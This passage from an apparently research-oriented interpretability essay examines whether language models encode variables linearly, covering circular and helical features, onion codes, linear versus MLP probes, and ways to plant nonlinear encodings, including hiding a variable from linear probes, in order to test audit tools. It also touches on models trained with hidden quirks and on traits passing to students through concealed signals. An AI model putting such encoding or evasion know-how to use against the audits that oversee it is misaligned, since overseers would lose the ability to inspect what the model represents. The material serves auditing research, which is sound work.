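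In ordinary web text, the gaps between days were also empty once the effect of the preceding text was removed. Across tens of thousands of excerpts ending in the name of a day, the activations for each day were scattered so widely that the clusters overlapped. For each excerpt, Gupta and colleagues substituted each of the other six days and subtracted the average activation of the seven versions. This reduced the scatter from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius and left seven distinct clusters, because the preceding text in each excerpt had shifted all seven days by roughly the same vector.

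Sentences expressing uncertainty about the day, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", also did not produce activations in the gaps between days on the ring. They moved the activation towards the centre along one day's spoke rather than round the ring towards the other day.

The smooth transitions that Wurgaft and colleagues observed seem to depend on the layer. At layer 28 an activation feeds almost directly into the output, so changing the activation gradually also changes the output gradually. When Gupta and colleagues used the same arithmetic questions but edited the day at layer 2, the output changed in steps.

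On the earlier reading of the circle, the model stores an angle that it could in principle set to any value. The new evidence suggests seven separate directions in calendar order, an arrangement that reflects which days are similar. This makes the feature more like the dog breeds, the earlier example of a reducible feature. The circle also looks more linear than before, because context adds the same vector whatever the day and a less certain day has a shorter vector, roughly as Olah's conditions of addition and scaling require.

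This revision is safer for days of the week than for other features. With only seven days, separate states are less surprising than they would be for colour or temperature, which Gupta and colleagues leave to future work. The evidence from sensitivity is weaker than the evidence from web text. Averaged over movements in all directions, sensitivity was only 12% higher between days than at them in Llama, and hardly differed in GPT-2 XL. It is also uncertain whether low sensitivity marks the activations a model normally produces.

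### Curves for counts and numbers

Quantities with many more values are a harder test for linear tools. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters it has used on the current line, although its input doesn't include that count.

After layer 1, a linear probe explained 98.5% of the variance in the character count, even though the model did not represent the count along a single direction. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of their variance. Replacing the count within those six dimensions was enough to change where the model broke the line.

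The extra dimensions let the counts lie on a curve, which keeps neighbouring counts apart at similar vector lengths. On a straight line, 150 counts would either crowd together or need some very long vectors. The extra dimensions also let the model rotate the curve, whereas in a single dimension a linear map could only stretch or shift the count. Some attention heads rotate the curve for the current count so that it lines up with the curve for the line width just before the limit, which makes these heads respond when the line is nearly full.

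Linear probes were still a poor way to start. Gurnee and colleagues began with one-dimensional regressions and made little progress because, as with OthelloGPT, it was hard to know what to look for. They probed for the wrong quantities and in the wrong places. For example, they did not expect the model to represent line width only at line breaks. They eventually found the right variables using features from a sparse dictionary.

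The activations for numbers have a similar shape. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) described the activations for the numbers 0 to 99 in three language models as a *helix*. It combines a line, along which the numbers increase, with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. On the circle with period 10, for instance, 7, 17 and 27 share a point.

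These circles make some properties easier for a linear probe to read. If a model stored numbers only along a line, no linear probe could separate even numbers from odd ones, because they alternate. On the circle with period 2, all even numbers fall on one point and all odd numbers on the opposite point, so a linear probe can separate them perfectly.

To test the helix, they fitted its nine coordinates to the activations and replaced the real activation for a number in an addition problem with the fit. In GPT-J, this raised the score of the correct answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the complete activation and 6.13 for its nine main directions of variation. The fit did worse than those nine directions on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so the helix probably leaves out something needed for other tasks.

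The helix, like the weekday circle, lies in a fixed subspace, so it is not an example of a nonlinear code. Kantamneni and Tegmark do count it as evidence against the strongest form of the linear representation hypothesis.

### Why text produces these shapes

Much of this geometry can be explained by how often words occur together. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, worked out the explanation for word embeddings, simple models that learn one vector per word from such counts. It runs as follows for the months:

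1. How often two months occur together, relative to how common each is, depends mainly on the time between them. January and February are related in about the same way as June and July.
2. Word embeddings learn the main patterns of variation in a table of these relationships.
3. When the entries of such a table depend only on distance around a cycle, its patterns are sine and cosine waves.
4. The slowest wave usually accounts for the most variation. Its sine and cosine give each month two coordinates, which place the months on a circle.
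5. Faster waves add smaller ripples in further dimensions.

For a sequence that does not wrap around, such as historical years, a similar argument gives an open curve with ripples.

The ripples let a linear probe read a position from a curve. Seven evenly spaced days have three pairs of waves, which fill the six dimensions mentioned above. The first pair is the plane in the worked example and explains 66% of the variance in the day's number. Adding the second pair raises this to 87%, and with all three a linear probe recovers the number exactly. Karkada and colleagues prove more generally that the error of the best linear probe shrinks as it uses more waves. In practice, noise limits this improvement because the faster waves are weaker.

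The circle also remained when Karkada and colleagues deleted the counts for pairs of months from Wikipedia's statistics. Many other words, such as "ski" and "beach", are seasonal, and their relationships to the months are enough to restore the order. The team's proofs cover only word embeddings, but the predicted shapes also match activations in large language models. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other kinds of symmetry and derives the circle of fifths for musical chords.

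Prieto and colleagues found the same circle of months in their word network, where a linear decoder explained 98% of the variance in the month words. Their simpler experiment with 12 artificial features suggests that the circle also depends on how many dimensions the network has. With fewer than six, the network arranged the features in a circle that reflected their correlations. With six to ten, it placed them in opposite pairs, and with twelve, it gave each feature its own perpendicular direction. Weight decay also favoured arrangements that follow the correlations.

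Some circles arise from the task rather than from correlations in the data. Networks that learn modular addition develop them because the task calls for sines and cosines, even though no two numbers occur together more often than any other two. Prieto and colleagues also saw the task shape the representation in a network that learned the relative positions of American cities, which developed something close to a map. Linear probes predicted the coordinates of cities left out of the probes' training with an average R² of 0.98. A linear probe can read the quantities that make up such a shape, whether it comes from correlations or from the task.

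### Which audit tools curved features mislead

Circular and curved features are therefore poor precedents for codes that linear tools miss. Each of these features has a fixed subspace that linear probes can find, whereas items in an onion code share their directions. On held-out web text, Gupta and colleagues could identify the day almost perfectly from such a subspace at the position of the day's name. Linear tools run into problems with these features when an auditor assumes that the feature has only one dimension.

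| Tool | Result on a circle or curve |
|---|---|
| Linear probe for one value, such as Monday | Reliable |
| Linear regression for position | Good on the line-break curve, but wrong about the order on a bare circle |
| Linear regression for sine and cosine | Reliable on a circle |
| Replacing one value's average activation with another's | Reliable in early layers |
| Moving gradually between two values | Passes through states the model may never use |
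| Inspecting one sparse-autoencoder feature | Shows only a fragment |
| Erasing one direction | Leaves much of the feature in place |

Sparse autoencoders keep the information in a curved representation but split its shape across features. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained five kinds on Llama 3.1 8B, and none represented a curve with a small, dedicated set of features. In the case of calendar years, some features responded to the decade and others to the last digit. Someone who inspects one such feature may well misunderstand what the model represents, and changing that feature alone can push the activation off the curve.

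Bhalla and colleagues also found that grouping features by how similar their directions are, as Engels and colleagues had done, did not put features of the same concept together. Grouping them by how often they are active together worked better. But this comparison used only three features for each of three concepts. Engels and colleagues' method relies on chains of neighbouring directions, and with only three features a chain is likely to have gaps. The result therefore does not show that their method fails on a full dictionary.

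Erasing a single direction can cause a worse mistake. Suppose an auditor tries to remove "Monday" from the seven-point example by erasing the first coordinate, which is the direction the Monday probe uses. The second coordinate still has a different value for every day. Monday's value is 0, in the middle of the other six, so a linear probe can no longer pick it out, but a small MLP probe easily could. The auditor would conclude that the information was gone, but the edit had turned a linear feature into a nonlinear code. To avoid this, the auditor has to erase every dimension that carries the day, including the ripples, and then check the result with a nonlinear probe.

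## Looking for nonlinear codes in pretrained language models

Neither the circles in language models nor the onion codes in small recurrent networks show that a language model trained in the ordinary way would put a variable it uses into a nonlinear code. In August 2025, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reported that no such example was known in a pretrained large language model. That still seems true in December 2026, although an example could have gone unnoticed because papers describe such findings in so many different terms. Several papers report something nonlinear inside a language model, but none establishes that the model uses a nonlinear code.

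### Candidates in the literature

The September 2026 survey by Lee and colleagues lists six papers with counterexamples to the linear representation hypothesis. One describes the onion code, and four describe circles or spirals, including a spiral of chemical elements in Llama 3 70B. The circles and spirals fit inside a fixed subspace of a few dimensions, so they are not nonlinear codes in the sense used here. The sixth paper reports a geometry called "centroid affinity", in one case for the word "an" in the last layer of GPT-2 Large. If the feature is that the model is about to write "an", a linear readout must exist there too, because the output step scores every possible next word with an inner product.

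The size of numbers is a candidate for a nonlinear code, but the code is roughly linear if we treat the logarithm as the variable. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) found that language models represent numbers on a roughly logarithmic scale. Differences in logarithm explained 55 to 63% of the variation in the distance between two numbers' activations, compared with 8 to 15% for differences in the number of digits. A model that stores the logarithm along a direction represents the number itself nonlinearly, but we can identify the logarithm as a variable from the task, since a model needs it to compare ratios.

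A linear probe for the number would also do fairly well on such a model. The best linear readout from the logarithm explains 75% of the variance for numbers spread evenly from just above zero to some maximum, and 99% for numbers between 10 and 20.

The most promising candidate involves *function vectors*. Researchers compute a function vector from a model's activations on a few examples of a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. Adding it to the activations for a new input makes the model do the task without examples. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested whether decoders could read the answers from the activations, for 12 tasks on each of 6 models. The simplest decoder, the *logit lens*, applies the model's own output step to an earlier activation. It worked in 61 of the 72 cases. The *tuned lens*, which first applies a learned linear correction, worked in one more. In five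 cases only an MLP probe worked, and in the other five none of the decoders did.

The paper concludes that in the five MLP-only cases the function vector works through a nonlinearly encoded subspace. This doesn't follow, because the comparison doesn't include an ordinary linear probe trained to predict the answer. The logit lens detects only information along directions that the unembedding (the model's output step) reads, and the tuned lens learns to approximate the model's final output in general. Both could miss information along some other direction that a linear probe could easily find. The paper itself describes some of the missing information as lying "in a direction the unembedding cannot read".

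The paper's controls were more careful. In six cases the MLP probe scored well on both the real answers and control labels, and the paper counted these as failures to find anything.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) has a similar problem in its definition of nonlinear encoding. It places a small nonlinear network before the output step, measures how much this improves on the logit lens, and takes a large improvement as a sign of nonlinear encoding. If a model stores a variable along (1, 0) at some layer and the output step reads only (0, 1), the improvement will be large even though the variable has a direction and a rotation would have been enough to expose it.

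### Instructions that interact nonlinearly

In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) studied how the OLMo-2 language models represent instructions such as "Given an adjective, state its antonym". They took the activation at the last token of the instruction and inserted it into a run where a filler token replaced the instruction. Then they measured how far the correct answer rose in the model's ranking of possible next words.

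Inserting the activations from two layers together usually helped more than the sum of their separate effects. Bigoulaeva and colleagues call this *superadditivity* and argue that it raises questions about the scope of the linear representation hypothesis.

The storage itself appears to be linear. A linear probe trained on some paraphrases of the instructions classified other paraphrases into the eight tasks with more than 98% accuracy. Paraphrases of an instruction share many words, so the probe may have relied on vocabulary instead of the task, but that information would also be stored linearly.

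A network can produce superadditivity from features that each have their own direction. Suppose a neuron takes two features with strengths *a* and *b* as input and outputs max(0, *a* + *b* − 1). If each has a strength of 0.8, either one alone produces 0, but together they produce 0.6. Neurons with thresholds allow a network to compute nonlinear functions, and they are compatible with the linear representation hypothesis.

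Part of the effect may also come from measuring the reciprocal of the answer's rank, which rises by 0.09 when the answer moves from 100th place to 10th, but by 0.9 when it moves from 10th to 1st. But Bigoulaeva and colleagues saw the same pattern in the answer's raw score, so the measure doesn't explain the whole effect.

The finding still matters for an audit. If a variable has little effect unless it is present at two layers, an auditor who edits one layer at a time will underestimate how much the model uses it.

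### Does the length of an activation carry a variable?

A variable stored in the length of the whole activation would be a nonlinear code. Suppose activations point in all directions equally often, and those for "yes" are twice as long as those for "no". A linear probe would do no better than guessing, while a degree-2 probe could compute the squared length and recover the answer perfectly.

Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, tested whether the length and direction of activations play separate roles in Pythia-410M. They either rotated middle-layer activations without changing their length or rescaled them without changing their direction, moving them the same distance in both cases. At a distance of 5, with activations typically 15 to 25 long, rotation raised the model's loss by 3.76 and rescaling raised it by 0.70.

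The order reversed on subject-verb agreement, where the model had to choose between sentences such as "The dogs run" and "The dogs runs". Rescaling lowered accuracy from 89.5% to 69.1%. Rotation lowered it only to 87.9%, which is odd given that rotation nearly doubled the loss.

Vardhan and Teja suggest that length encodes a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. The correlation they found was 0.142, so length accounts for about 2% of the variance in depth. Rescaling reduced the correlation to 0.036, but random changes to length would weaken its correlation with anything, and rotation preserves length by design. They also trained probes to read a word's part of speech:

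| What the probe sees | Accuracy on part of speech |
|---|---|
| Whole activation | 82.3% |
| Direction only | 81.6% |
| Length only | 29.7% |
| Guessing | 16.7% |

Rescaling could harm grammar even if length represents nothing. Each layer normalizes the activation before using it but adds its own output to the original, unnormalized activation. Doubling an activation's length therefore halves the relative weight of whatever the next layer adds. Length thus looks more like a general control on the weight of existing content relative to new content than a place to store a separate variable.

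The result also depends on the model. In TinyLlama, which uses a different kind of normalization, Vardhan and Teja found that small rescalings raised the loss about five times as much as rotations did.

### Linear and MLP probes on the same activations

A broader way to look for nonlinear codes is to train linear and MLP probes on the same activations and see where the MLP performs better. Among results published for each layer, the largest gap is in the text encoder of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. The encoder is a transformer that processes text, though it isn't a language model in the usual sense.

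Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, trained probes to name a spatial relation in a caption from the activation at its end. They then changed the relation, for example from "on" to "beneath", and measured how often the probe named the new one. The scores below are accuracies minus the 1/16 expected from guessing, and the last row is for probes that saw only how often each word occurred:

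| Input to the probe | Linear probe | MLP probe |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 | 0.045 | 0.214 |
| Layer 4 | 0.111 | 0.177 |
| Layer 8 | 0.070 | 0.111 |
| Layer 10 | 0.057 | 0.053 |
| Layer 12 (last) | 0.066 | 0.086 |
| Word counts | 0.359 | 0.218 |

At layer 2 the MLP probe does about as well as it does on word counts, so it may only be recovering which words the caption contains. That doesn't explain why the linear probe does so badly there. Interference might, since the captions average 37 words and a nonlinear decoder can filter out interference even when the storage is linear. There is also little sign that CLIP uses the relation at this position, because neither probe can recover much of it by the last layer, where CLIP compares the caption with an image.

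An early gap between MLP and linear probes can also mean that the network has not yet computed the variable. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) found this in PatchTST, a transformer that forecasts series such as electricity use. For properties such as volatility, MLP probes reached their best accuracy at the embedding, before the first transformer layer. Linear probes improved only after an MLP block. Volatility depends on the squares of changes in the series, so a nonlinear probe can compute it from the raw numbers.

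The same problem arises with longer computations in language models. In *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of someone turning around in a room. At most layers, linear probes identified the direction and angle of each turn with more than 99% accuracy, but they were much less accurate at identifying which way the person ended up facing. MLP probes raised the accuracy, though Yang and colleagues do not say by how much. With both kinds of probe, accuracy was higher for Qwen2.5-VL-7B than for LLaMA2-7B, and Qwen's accuracy rose until about layer 20 and then fell.

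We would expect this improvement even without a nonlinear code for orientation. Turning 90 degrees in one direction leaves a person facing the same way as turning 270 degrees in the other. This is another case of the same-sign rule, and an MLP probe can compute part of the answer from the direction and angle of the turn, as probably happened with disc colours in OthelloGPT.

In other comparisons, the linear probe does better. *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (2025) compared linear and MLP probes for changes in a robot's surroundings, using a model that controls robots. The linear probe scored higher in 42 of 48 comparisons, and in 13 the advantage was significant at the 95% level. The MLP probe was never significantly better.

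*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) trained probes to detect whether a language model had read text containing malicious instructions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, linear probes scored 0.948 to 0.972 at the four layers tested, and MLP probes scored 0.892 to 0.947.

These results are good evidence that a linear probe is enough for the variables in question, but weaker evidence that nothing nonlinear is present. An MLP can closely approximate any linear function, so if it does clearly worse than a linear probe, it has overfitted or not trained well. The prompt-injection comparison used the same learning rate and ten passes over the data for every probe, which may have suited the linear probes better. An MLP probe that misses a linear signal could easily miss a nonlinear one too. A more informative test would keep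 the linear probe's predictions and train the MLP only to correct their errors.

### Nonlinear maps in a shared benchmark

The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task, a competition for interpretability methods, compared linear and nonlinear maps using interventions like the swaps in the causal-abstraction tests above. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) compared the entries with distributed alignment search, which uses a trained rotation as its map.

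One team entered two nonlinear variants. The simpler one passed the rotated coordinates through tanh, a function that squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. The other used a small MLP. The table gives the percentage of successful swaps, averaged over layers:

| Model and variable | Rotation | With tanh | With MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, continent of a city | 75 | 84 | 83 |
| Llama 3.1, country of a city | 58 | 70 | 70 |
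| Llama 3.1, language of a city | 63 | 72 | 72 |
| Llama 3.1, position of the correct option | 77 | no entry | 81 |
| Qwen2.5, position of the correct option | 78 | 78 | 81 |
| Llama 3.1, carried digit in addition | 54 | 53 | no entry |

The gains of 8 to 12 points on facts about cities may be evidence for linear storage. Arad and colleagues explain that the MLP operates only during training. If the map used for scoring is then linear, the gains came from finding better directions, rather than from capturing a nonlinear part of the encoding that the rotation missed. The MLP also did no better than tanh on these variables, although it can represent far more complicated codes.

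Arad and colleagues themselves warn that such flexible methods can find variables that are not in the model, and they ask for more controls. For the position variable in Qwen2.5, there was also little room for improvement, because the rotation already achieved 100% at its best layer.

The rotation and the tanh variant both failed on the carried digit, getting no more than 65% of swaps right even at the best layer of Llama 3.1. The model may add without using a carried digit, or it may store one in a form that both methods miss. The benchmark cannot distinguish these explanations.

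### Why finding nothing proves little

Most studies have not looked for nonlinear codes. A survey by Lee and colleagues lists nearly 40 papers that use the linear representation hypothesis to justify linear methods, and six that report counterexamples. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* notes that research on arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, truthfulness and several other subjects assumes that a linear map can find the variable if it is there. Such a study can discover a direction, but if it fails, the variable may be absent or stored nonlinearly. The published successes are therefore a poor guide to the proportion of variables that models store linearly.

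Allowing any decoder at all is no solution, for the reasons given earlier. A search needs nonlinear hypotheses specific enough to fail.

Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026) give an example from outside language models in *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*. They studied a small LSTM that another group had trained to repeat English words sound by sound. They first measured how much each sound changed the network's state. Later sounds changed it less, as in an onion code, but the vector for a given sound also changed direction with its position.

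They expressed this as a formula with a shrinking scale and a steady rotation, and used it to edit one sound in the state. The edits worked better than edits based on a pure onion code or on a separate subspace for each position. A control showed that the improvement came from the rotation, not from the formula's extra adjustable numbers.

This network met the conditions under which GRUs had learned onion codes. It was the smallest version that could repeat all its training words, and it had to output the sounds in order. Its code is also closer to linear than a pure onion code, because the rotation gives different positions partly different directions. The result from Momeni and colleagues therefore strengthens the case that narrow recurrent networks store sequences partly by scale, but it adds little reason to expect the same in a large transformer.

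### A search that would count as strong evidence

A convincing search would choose its variables before anyone had probed for them, and would use only variables that the model's behaviour shows it has information about. It should include the conditions that favour nonlinear codes, such as a single activation having to summarize a long list.

Researchers would then try linear tools with several dimensions, several layers and related variables that the task calls for. Where these tools fail, researchers could test a short list of nonlinear codes, such as the same-sign rule, packing and storage by scale. A code would count only if edits based on it controlled the output on new kinds of input where fixed vectors failed, and if the same method found nothing in a network with random weights. One such case in an ordinary language model would overturn the claim that no example is known.

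If the search found no nonlinear codes, the number of variables searched would limit how common such codes could be. If a proportion *p* of variables have one, the chance that none of *N* independently chosen variables do is (1 − *p*)^*N*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*N*. Finding none among 300 variables, with a search that detects every nonlinear code, would therefore suggest that fewer than about 1% of such variables have one.

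A search can miss codes, so researchers would also have to plant nonlinear codes in the same model and count how many their method found. If it found half of them, the limit would rise to about 2%. This assumes that the codes training produces are as easy to find as the planted ones.

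## Comparing a planted encoding with a learned one

Planting encodings to measure how many a search misses works only if they resemble the ones that training would produce. The resemblance depends partly on the planting method, because each method leaves different choices to training.

### Three ways to plant an encoding

Suppose a builder wants to store a variable *b*, which is 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", by the same-sign rule. They can pick a second sign *r* that has nothing to do with *b*, such as 1 at odd positions in the text and −1 at even ones, and store the pair (*r*, *rb*). The two signs then agree only for "yes". A network can easily write and read this code, because

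*rb* = |*r* + *b*| − 1 and *b* = |*r* + *rb*| − 1,

and two neurons are enough to compute an absolute value.

The builder could set the weights of these four neurons by hand, or use a compiler for longer computations. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns short, readable programs into transformer weights without training. One of its programs computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". The compiled model's activations have 14 numbers, of which 12 hold the input, one marks each "x" and one holds the answer. The compiler gives every variable its own subspace at right angles to all the others, so the storage is linear unless the builder changes it.

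Alternatively, the builder can fix part of a network and train the rest. Lindner and colleagues froze a compiled model's weights and trained a single matrix to compress the activations into fewer dimensions, penalizing departures from each layer's original output. The model that counts "x" worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. A model that sorts numbers also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals. The compiled version had a separate direction for each position in the sorted list, but training the matrix seemed to have placed all the positions along one direction.

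The last method is to train the whole network with an extra objective that rewards the chosen form. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) used this method to build *InterpBench*, a benchmark of 86 small transformers. During training, they swapped the activations of a component, such as an attention head, between two inputs, and rewarded the network if its output changed as a known algorithm predicts. They also penalized the network if swapping the activations of any component outside the algorithm changed the output.

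This objective determines which component holds each variable but leaves the geometry of the storage to training. It also guarantees little beyond what it tests. Swapping the activations of components outside the algorithm, or replacing them with averages, had almost no effect on the output, but setting them to zero did change it.

To plant the same-sign rule in this way, a builder could reward the network when a small MLP can read *b* at some layer and penalize it when a linear probe can. Training might then produce the pair (*r*, *rb*) or some other code that the linear probe can't read. The network might also keep *b* along a direction at a different layer.

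### Test models with nonlinear storage are rare

Published test models built to store a variable nonlinearly are hard to find. The clearest example is a toy version of the onion code in an appendix to the paper by Csordás and colleagues. They built it to illustrate the code and did not use it to score interpretability tools.

The closest thing to a scored test uses synthetic data instead of a network. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) cite onion codes as one reason to doubt that sparse autoencoders can find every concept. In the most common designs, each feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so the researchers generated data with a concept that no flat boundary separates from the others. Two standard designs scored at most 0.5 on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector. An autoencoder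 the researchers designed for such concepts scored 1.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports a similar test with a concept surrounded by others. The best single feature of a standard autoencoder scored 0.405, but a combination of seven scored 0.887. With another design, the score rose from 0.441 for one feature to 0.958 for three.

Both tests use a criterion that a linearly stored variable can also meet. Suppose a network stores the numbers 1, 2 and 3 at equal steps along one direction. No flat boundary separates 2 from both 1 and 3, but a linear regression would still find the number. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that concepts can be hard to separate in this way even if the underlying features are linear. A low score from a single autoencoder feature is therefore weak evidence that a variable would escape an audit.

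A concept may also need several features because of the autoencoder rather than the data. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, one flat boundary was enough for an easier concept. But when the autoencoder's dictionary was poorly aligned, the best single feature scored 0.475, while three together scored 0.996.

Synthetic data also leave out the later layers that might use the code and the training that might have produced a different one, so these tests can't show whether the planted structure is realistic.

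### What to compare

Six questions cover most of the ways in which a planted code can differ from a learned one:

1. How often does ordinary training reach the code, across random seeds and network widths?
2. What in the task or the architecture favours it?
3. Is there also a linear copy of the variable?
4. How does the code spread over *channels*, the individual numbers in an activation?
5. Do the network's own later layers decode it?
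6. Does it survive noise and further training?

Knowing that a network can express a solution is little help in predicting how often training will find it. In *Mind The Gap*, Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025) set the weights of small graph networks, which process points joined by links. One network explored a graph outwards from a starting point and another found the shortest routes through it, both without error. They then trained networks of the same size, about 500 parameters, from 1,024 random seeds. Even with changes to the architecture that suited the hand-set solutions, the best run scored 99.3% on exploration and 88.8% on shortest routes. If none of 1,024 runs finds a solution, training probably finds it less than 0.3% of the time.

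Accuracy alone doesn't identify which solution a network has learned. Larger networks trained by Saldyt and Kambhampati sometimes explored graphs perfectly, but their attention patterns soon diverged from those of the hand-set version. *ALTA* (2024), which presents another transformer compiler, also describes cases where training did not produce an algorithm that the architecture could express. These results concern algorithms rather than forms of storage, but the same caution applies to both. To count how often training produces a particular code, researchers have to examine the activations of every run, even those that solve the task.

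Two encodings can have the same geometry for different reasons. OthelloGPT stores the colour of a disc, *b*, in the same way as the planted pair, with whose turn it is as *r* and "mine" or "yours" as *rb*. It needs *rb* to predict legal moves, whereas the planted *rb* serves only to hide *b*. An auditor of OthelloGPT could think of "mine" by considering the task, but nothing about the task would suggest multiplying *b* by the parity of its position. The planted encoding is therefore harder to find, even though a linear probe for *b* fails on both.

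A planted nonlinear encoding can leave a linear copy of the variable in the network, because hiding a variable usually requires reading it first. The two neurons that compute |*r* + *b*| take *b* as a linear input, so *b* must have a direction just before they act. In a transformer, that direction remains in later layers unless something subtracts it. If the builder overlooks this, an audit may succeed by finding the linear copy instead of the nonlinear one. Later layers may also use only the linear copy. To find out, researchers would have to probe every layer and intervene on each copy separately.

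A hand-set code often puts each variable in a single channel. The shortest-route network, for instance, stores the distance in one channel and whether it has visited a point in another. Saldyt and Kambhampati contrast this with the dense solutions that training tends to find. Tools that inspect channels one by one will do unrealistically well on a hand-set model of this kind. The builder can remove this advantage by rotating the activations and adjusting the weights that read and write them, which spreads every variable over many channels without affecting what a linear probe can read.

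Builders can plant an encoding that only their own external decoder reads. A learned encoding is more likely to be used by the network, which limits the form it can take. If no later layer decodes the planted encoding, intervening on it will not change the output, so tools that rely on interventions will miss it regardless of its geometry.

Further training can show whether a planted code is stable. When Saldyt and Kambhampati continued to train their hand-set networks, accuracy fell from 100% to averages of about 81% and 82% for the two algorithms. The standard deviation was about 15 points, and the outcome depended heavily on the order of the training data. The learned networks were also in flatter regions of the loss than the hand-set ones, where small changes to the weights increase the loss less.

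Accuracy can also stay high while the form of the code changes, as happened in the sorting model, so researchers should repeat the test for nonlinearity after the extra training. Even if the code is stable, training from a random start may almost never reach it, so researchers still need to count how many random seeds lead to it.

### The onion code, planted and learned

The onion code is the only nonlinear code for which both a planted and a learned version seem to exist. In the toy version by Csordás and colleagues, a state **h** starts at zero and changes by

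**h**_new = **h**_old + *s* · **x**,

where **x** is the vector for the current symbol and *s* is a single number. For the first symbol *s* is 1, and each later symbol multiplies it by 0.4. When output begins, *s* becomes −1 and shrinks in the same way, so feeding each output back in subtracts exactly what the network added for that symbol. Training chooses only the symbol vectors and the output layer. All five runs reached perfect accuracy.

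This result shows that training can find suitable vectors once the builder has fixed the code. The fixed update rule allowed no other code, so the result leaves open whether training would produce this one unaided. The toy model also keeps the scale *s* outside the state, whereas a trained recurrent network has to use the state itself to keep track of its position.

The trained GRUs had no such restriction. At widths 48 and 64, where only the onion edit worked, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 3 points over five runs. With so little variation, all five runs at each width probably learned something close to an onion code. Five out of five is still limited evidence of how often training leads to such a code, since even a 55% chance per run would give that result in one experiment out of 20.

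| Check | Planted toy model | Trained GRUs of width 48 and 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Forced by the design | Probably all five runs at each width, on one task |
| Pressure | None needed | Narrow state with feedback; other settings unmeasured |
| Linear copy | Ruled out by the design | None of the whole sequence; single positions unmeasured |
| Channels | The same ratio, 0.4, in all of them | A separate fitted scale for each; how much they differ is unreported |
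| Use by the network | Yes | Yes |
| Noise | Unmeasured | Works in 16-bit precision; added noise unmeasured |
| Further training | Unmeasured | Unmeasured |

The planted and learned encodings are most clearly alike in how they are used, because both networks decode the state themselves. Neither encoding allows a linear readout of the whole sequence. However, the share of sequences that a linear probe recovered in full rose with GRU width, from 1% at width 64 to 31% at 128 and 89% at 256. A planted onion code with no linear component therefore resembles only the narrowest of these networks.

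The remaining comparison is how much the scales differ across channels, which affects how hard the code is to read. Csordás and colleagues do not report this variation for the scales they fitted to the trained networks. Suppose half of the channels shrink by a factor of 0.3 per position and the other half by 0.5. If a symbol's vector is equally strong in both halves in first place, its direction in fifth place differs by about 38 degrees. A linear probe could use some of that difference, whereas in the toy model the angle is always zero. Reporting the angles between a symbol's vectors in different positions would show directly how close the learned code comes to distinguishing positions by magnitude alone.

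If the toy model's symbol vectors are at right angles and have length one, the fourth, fifth and sixth symbols have scales of 0.064, 0.026 and 0.010. With random noise of 0.01 in the reading for each symbol, the toy model would usually recover the first four symbols, often miss the fifth and almost always miss the sixth. The trained networks might do better, since they could use larger vectors or let some channels shrink more slowly, but nobody seems to have measured this.

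The most informative missing test would be to set a GRU's weights to approximate the toy code and then continue training it on the same task, with and without feedback and at several widths. At width 1,024, ordinary training gives each position its own subspace. If a planted onion code persisted at that width, it would be a stable solution that training doesn't normally reach. If it drifted towards separate subspaces, an onion code in a wide network would be an artefact of planting.

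### The same behaviour can be easy or hard to read

The planting method can affect how well tools perform even when the planted content stays the same. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues found that a tool that uses interventions to look for circuits clearly outperformed one that uses gradients, although an earlier comparison on fewer tasks had found little difference. Their models had very small gradients, possibly because the researchers had trained them until the extra objectives reached perfect scores, so part of the gap between the tools may come from the planting method.

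Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) provide the most systematic evidence in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They trained 61 language models, each to show one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in military contexts. The models came from the OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families and had about a billion parameters each.

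They used seven training methods. In six of them, they trained the otherwise finished model further on one of three kinds of data, with or without unrelated data mixed in: example conversations, synthetic documents that conveyed the quirk, or pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In the seventh, *integrated* training, they inserted the quirk into the preference data that OLMo's developers had originally used, which is closer to how an unintended quirk might arise.

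They also made 96 models by *distillation*, in which a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher that already has the quirk. The student always came from the other model family, because a student that shares the teacher's base model can pick up traits through hidden signals in the teacher's outputs.

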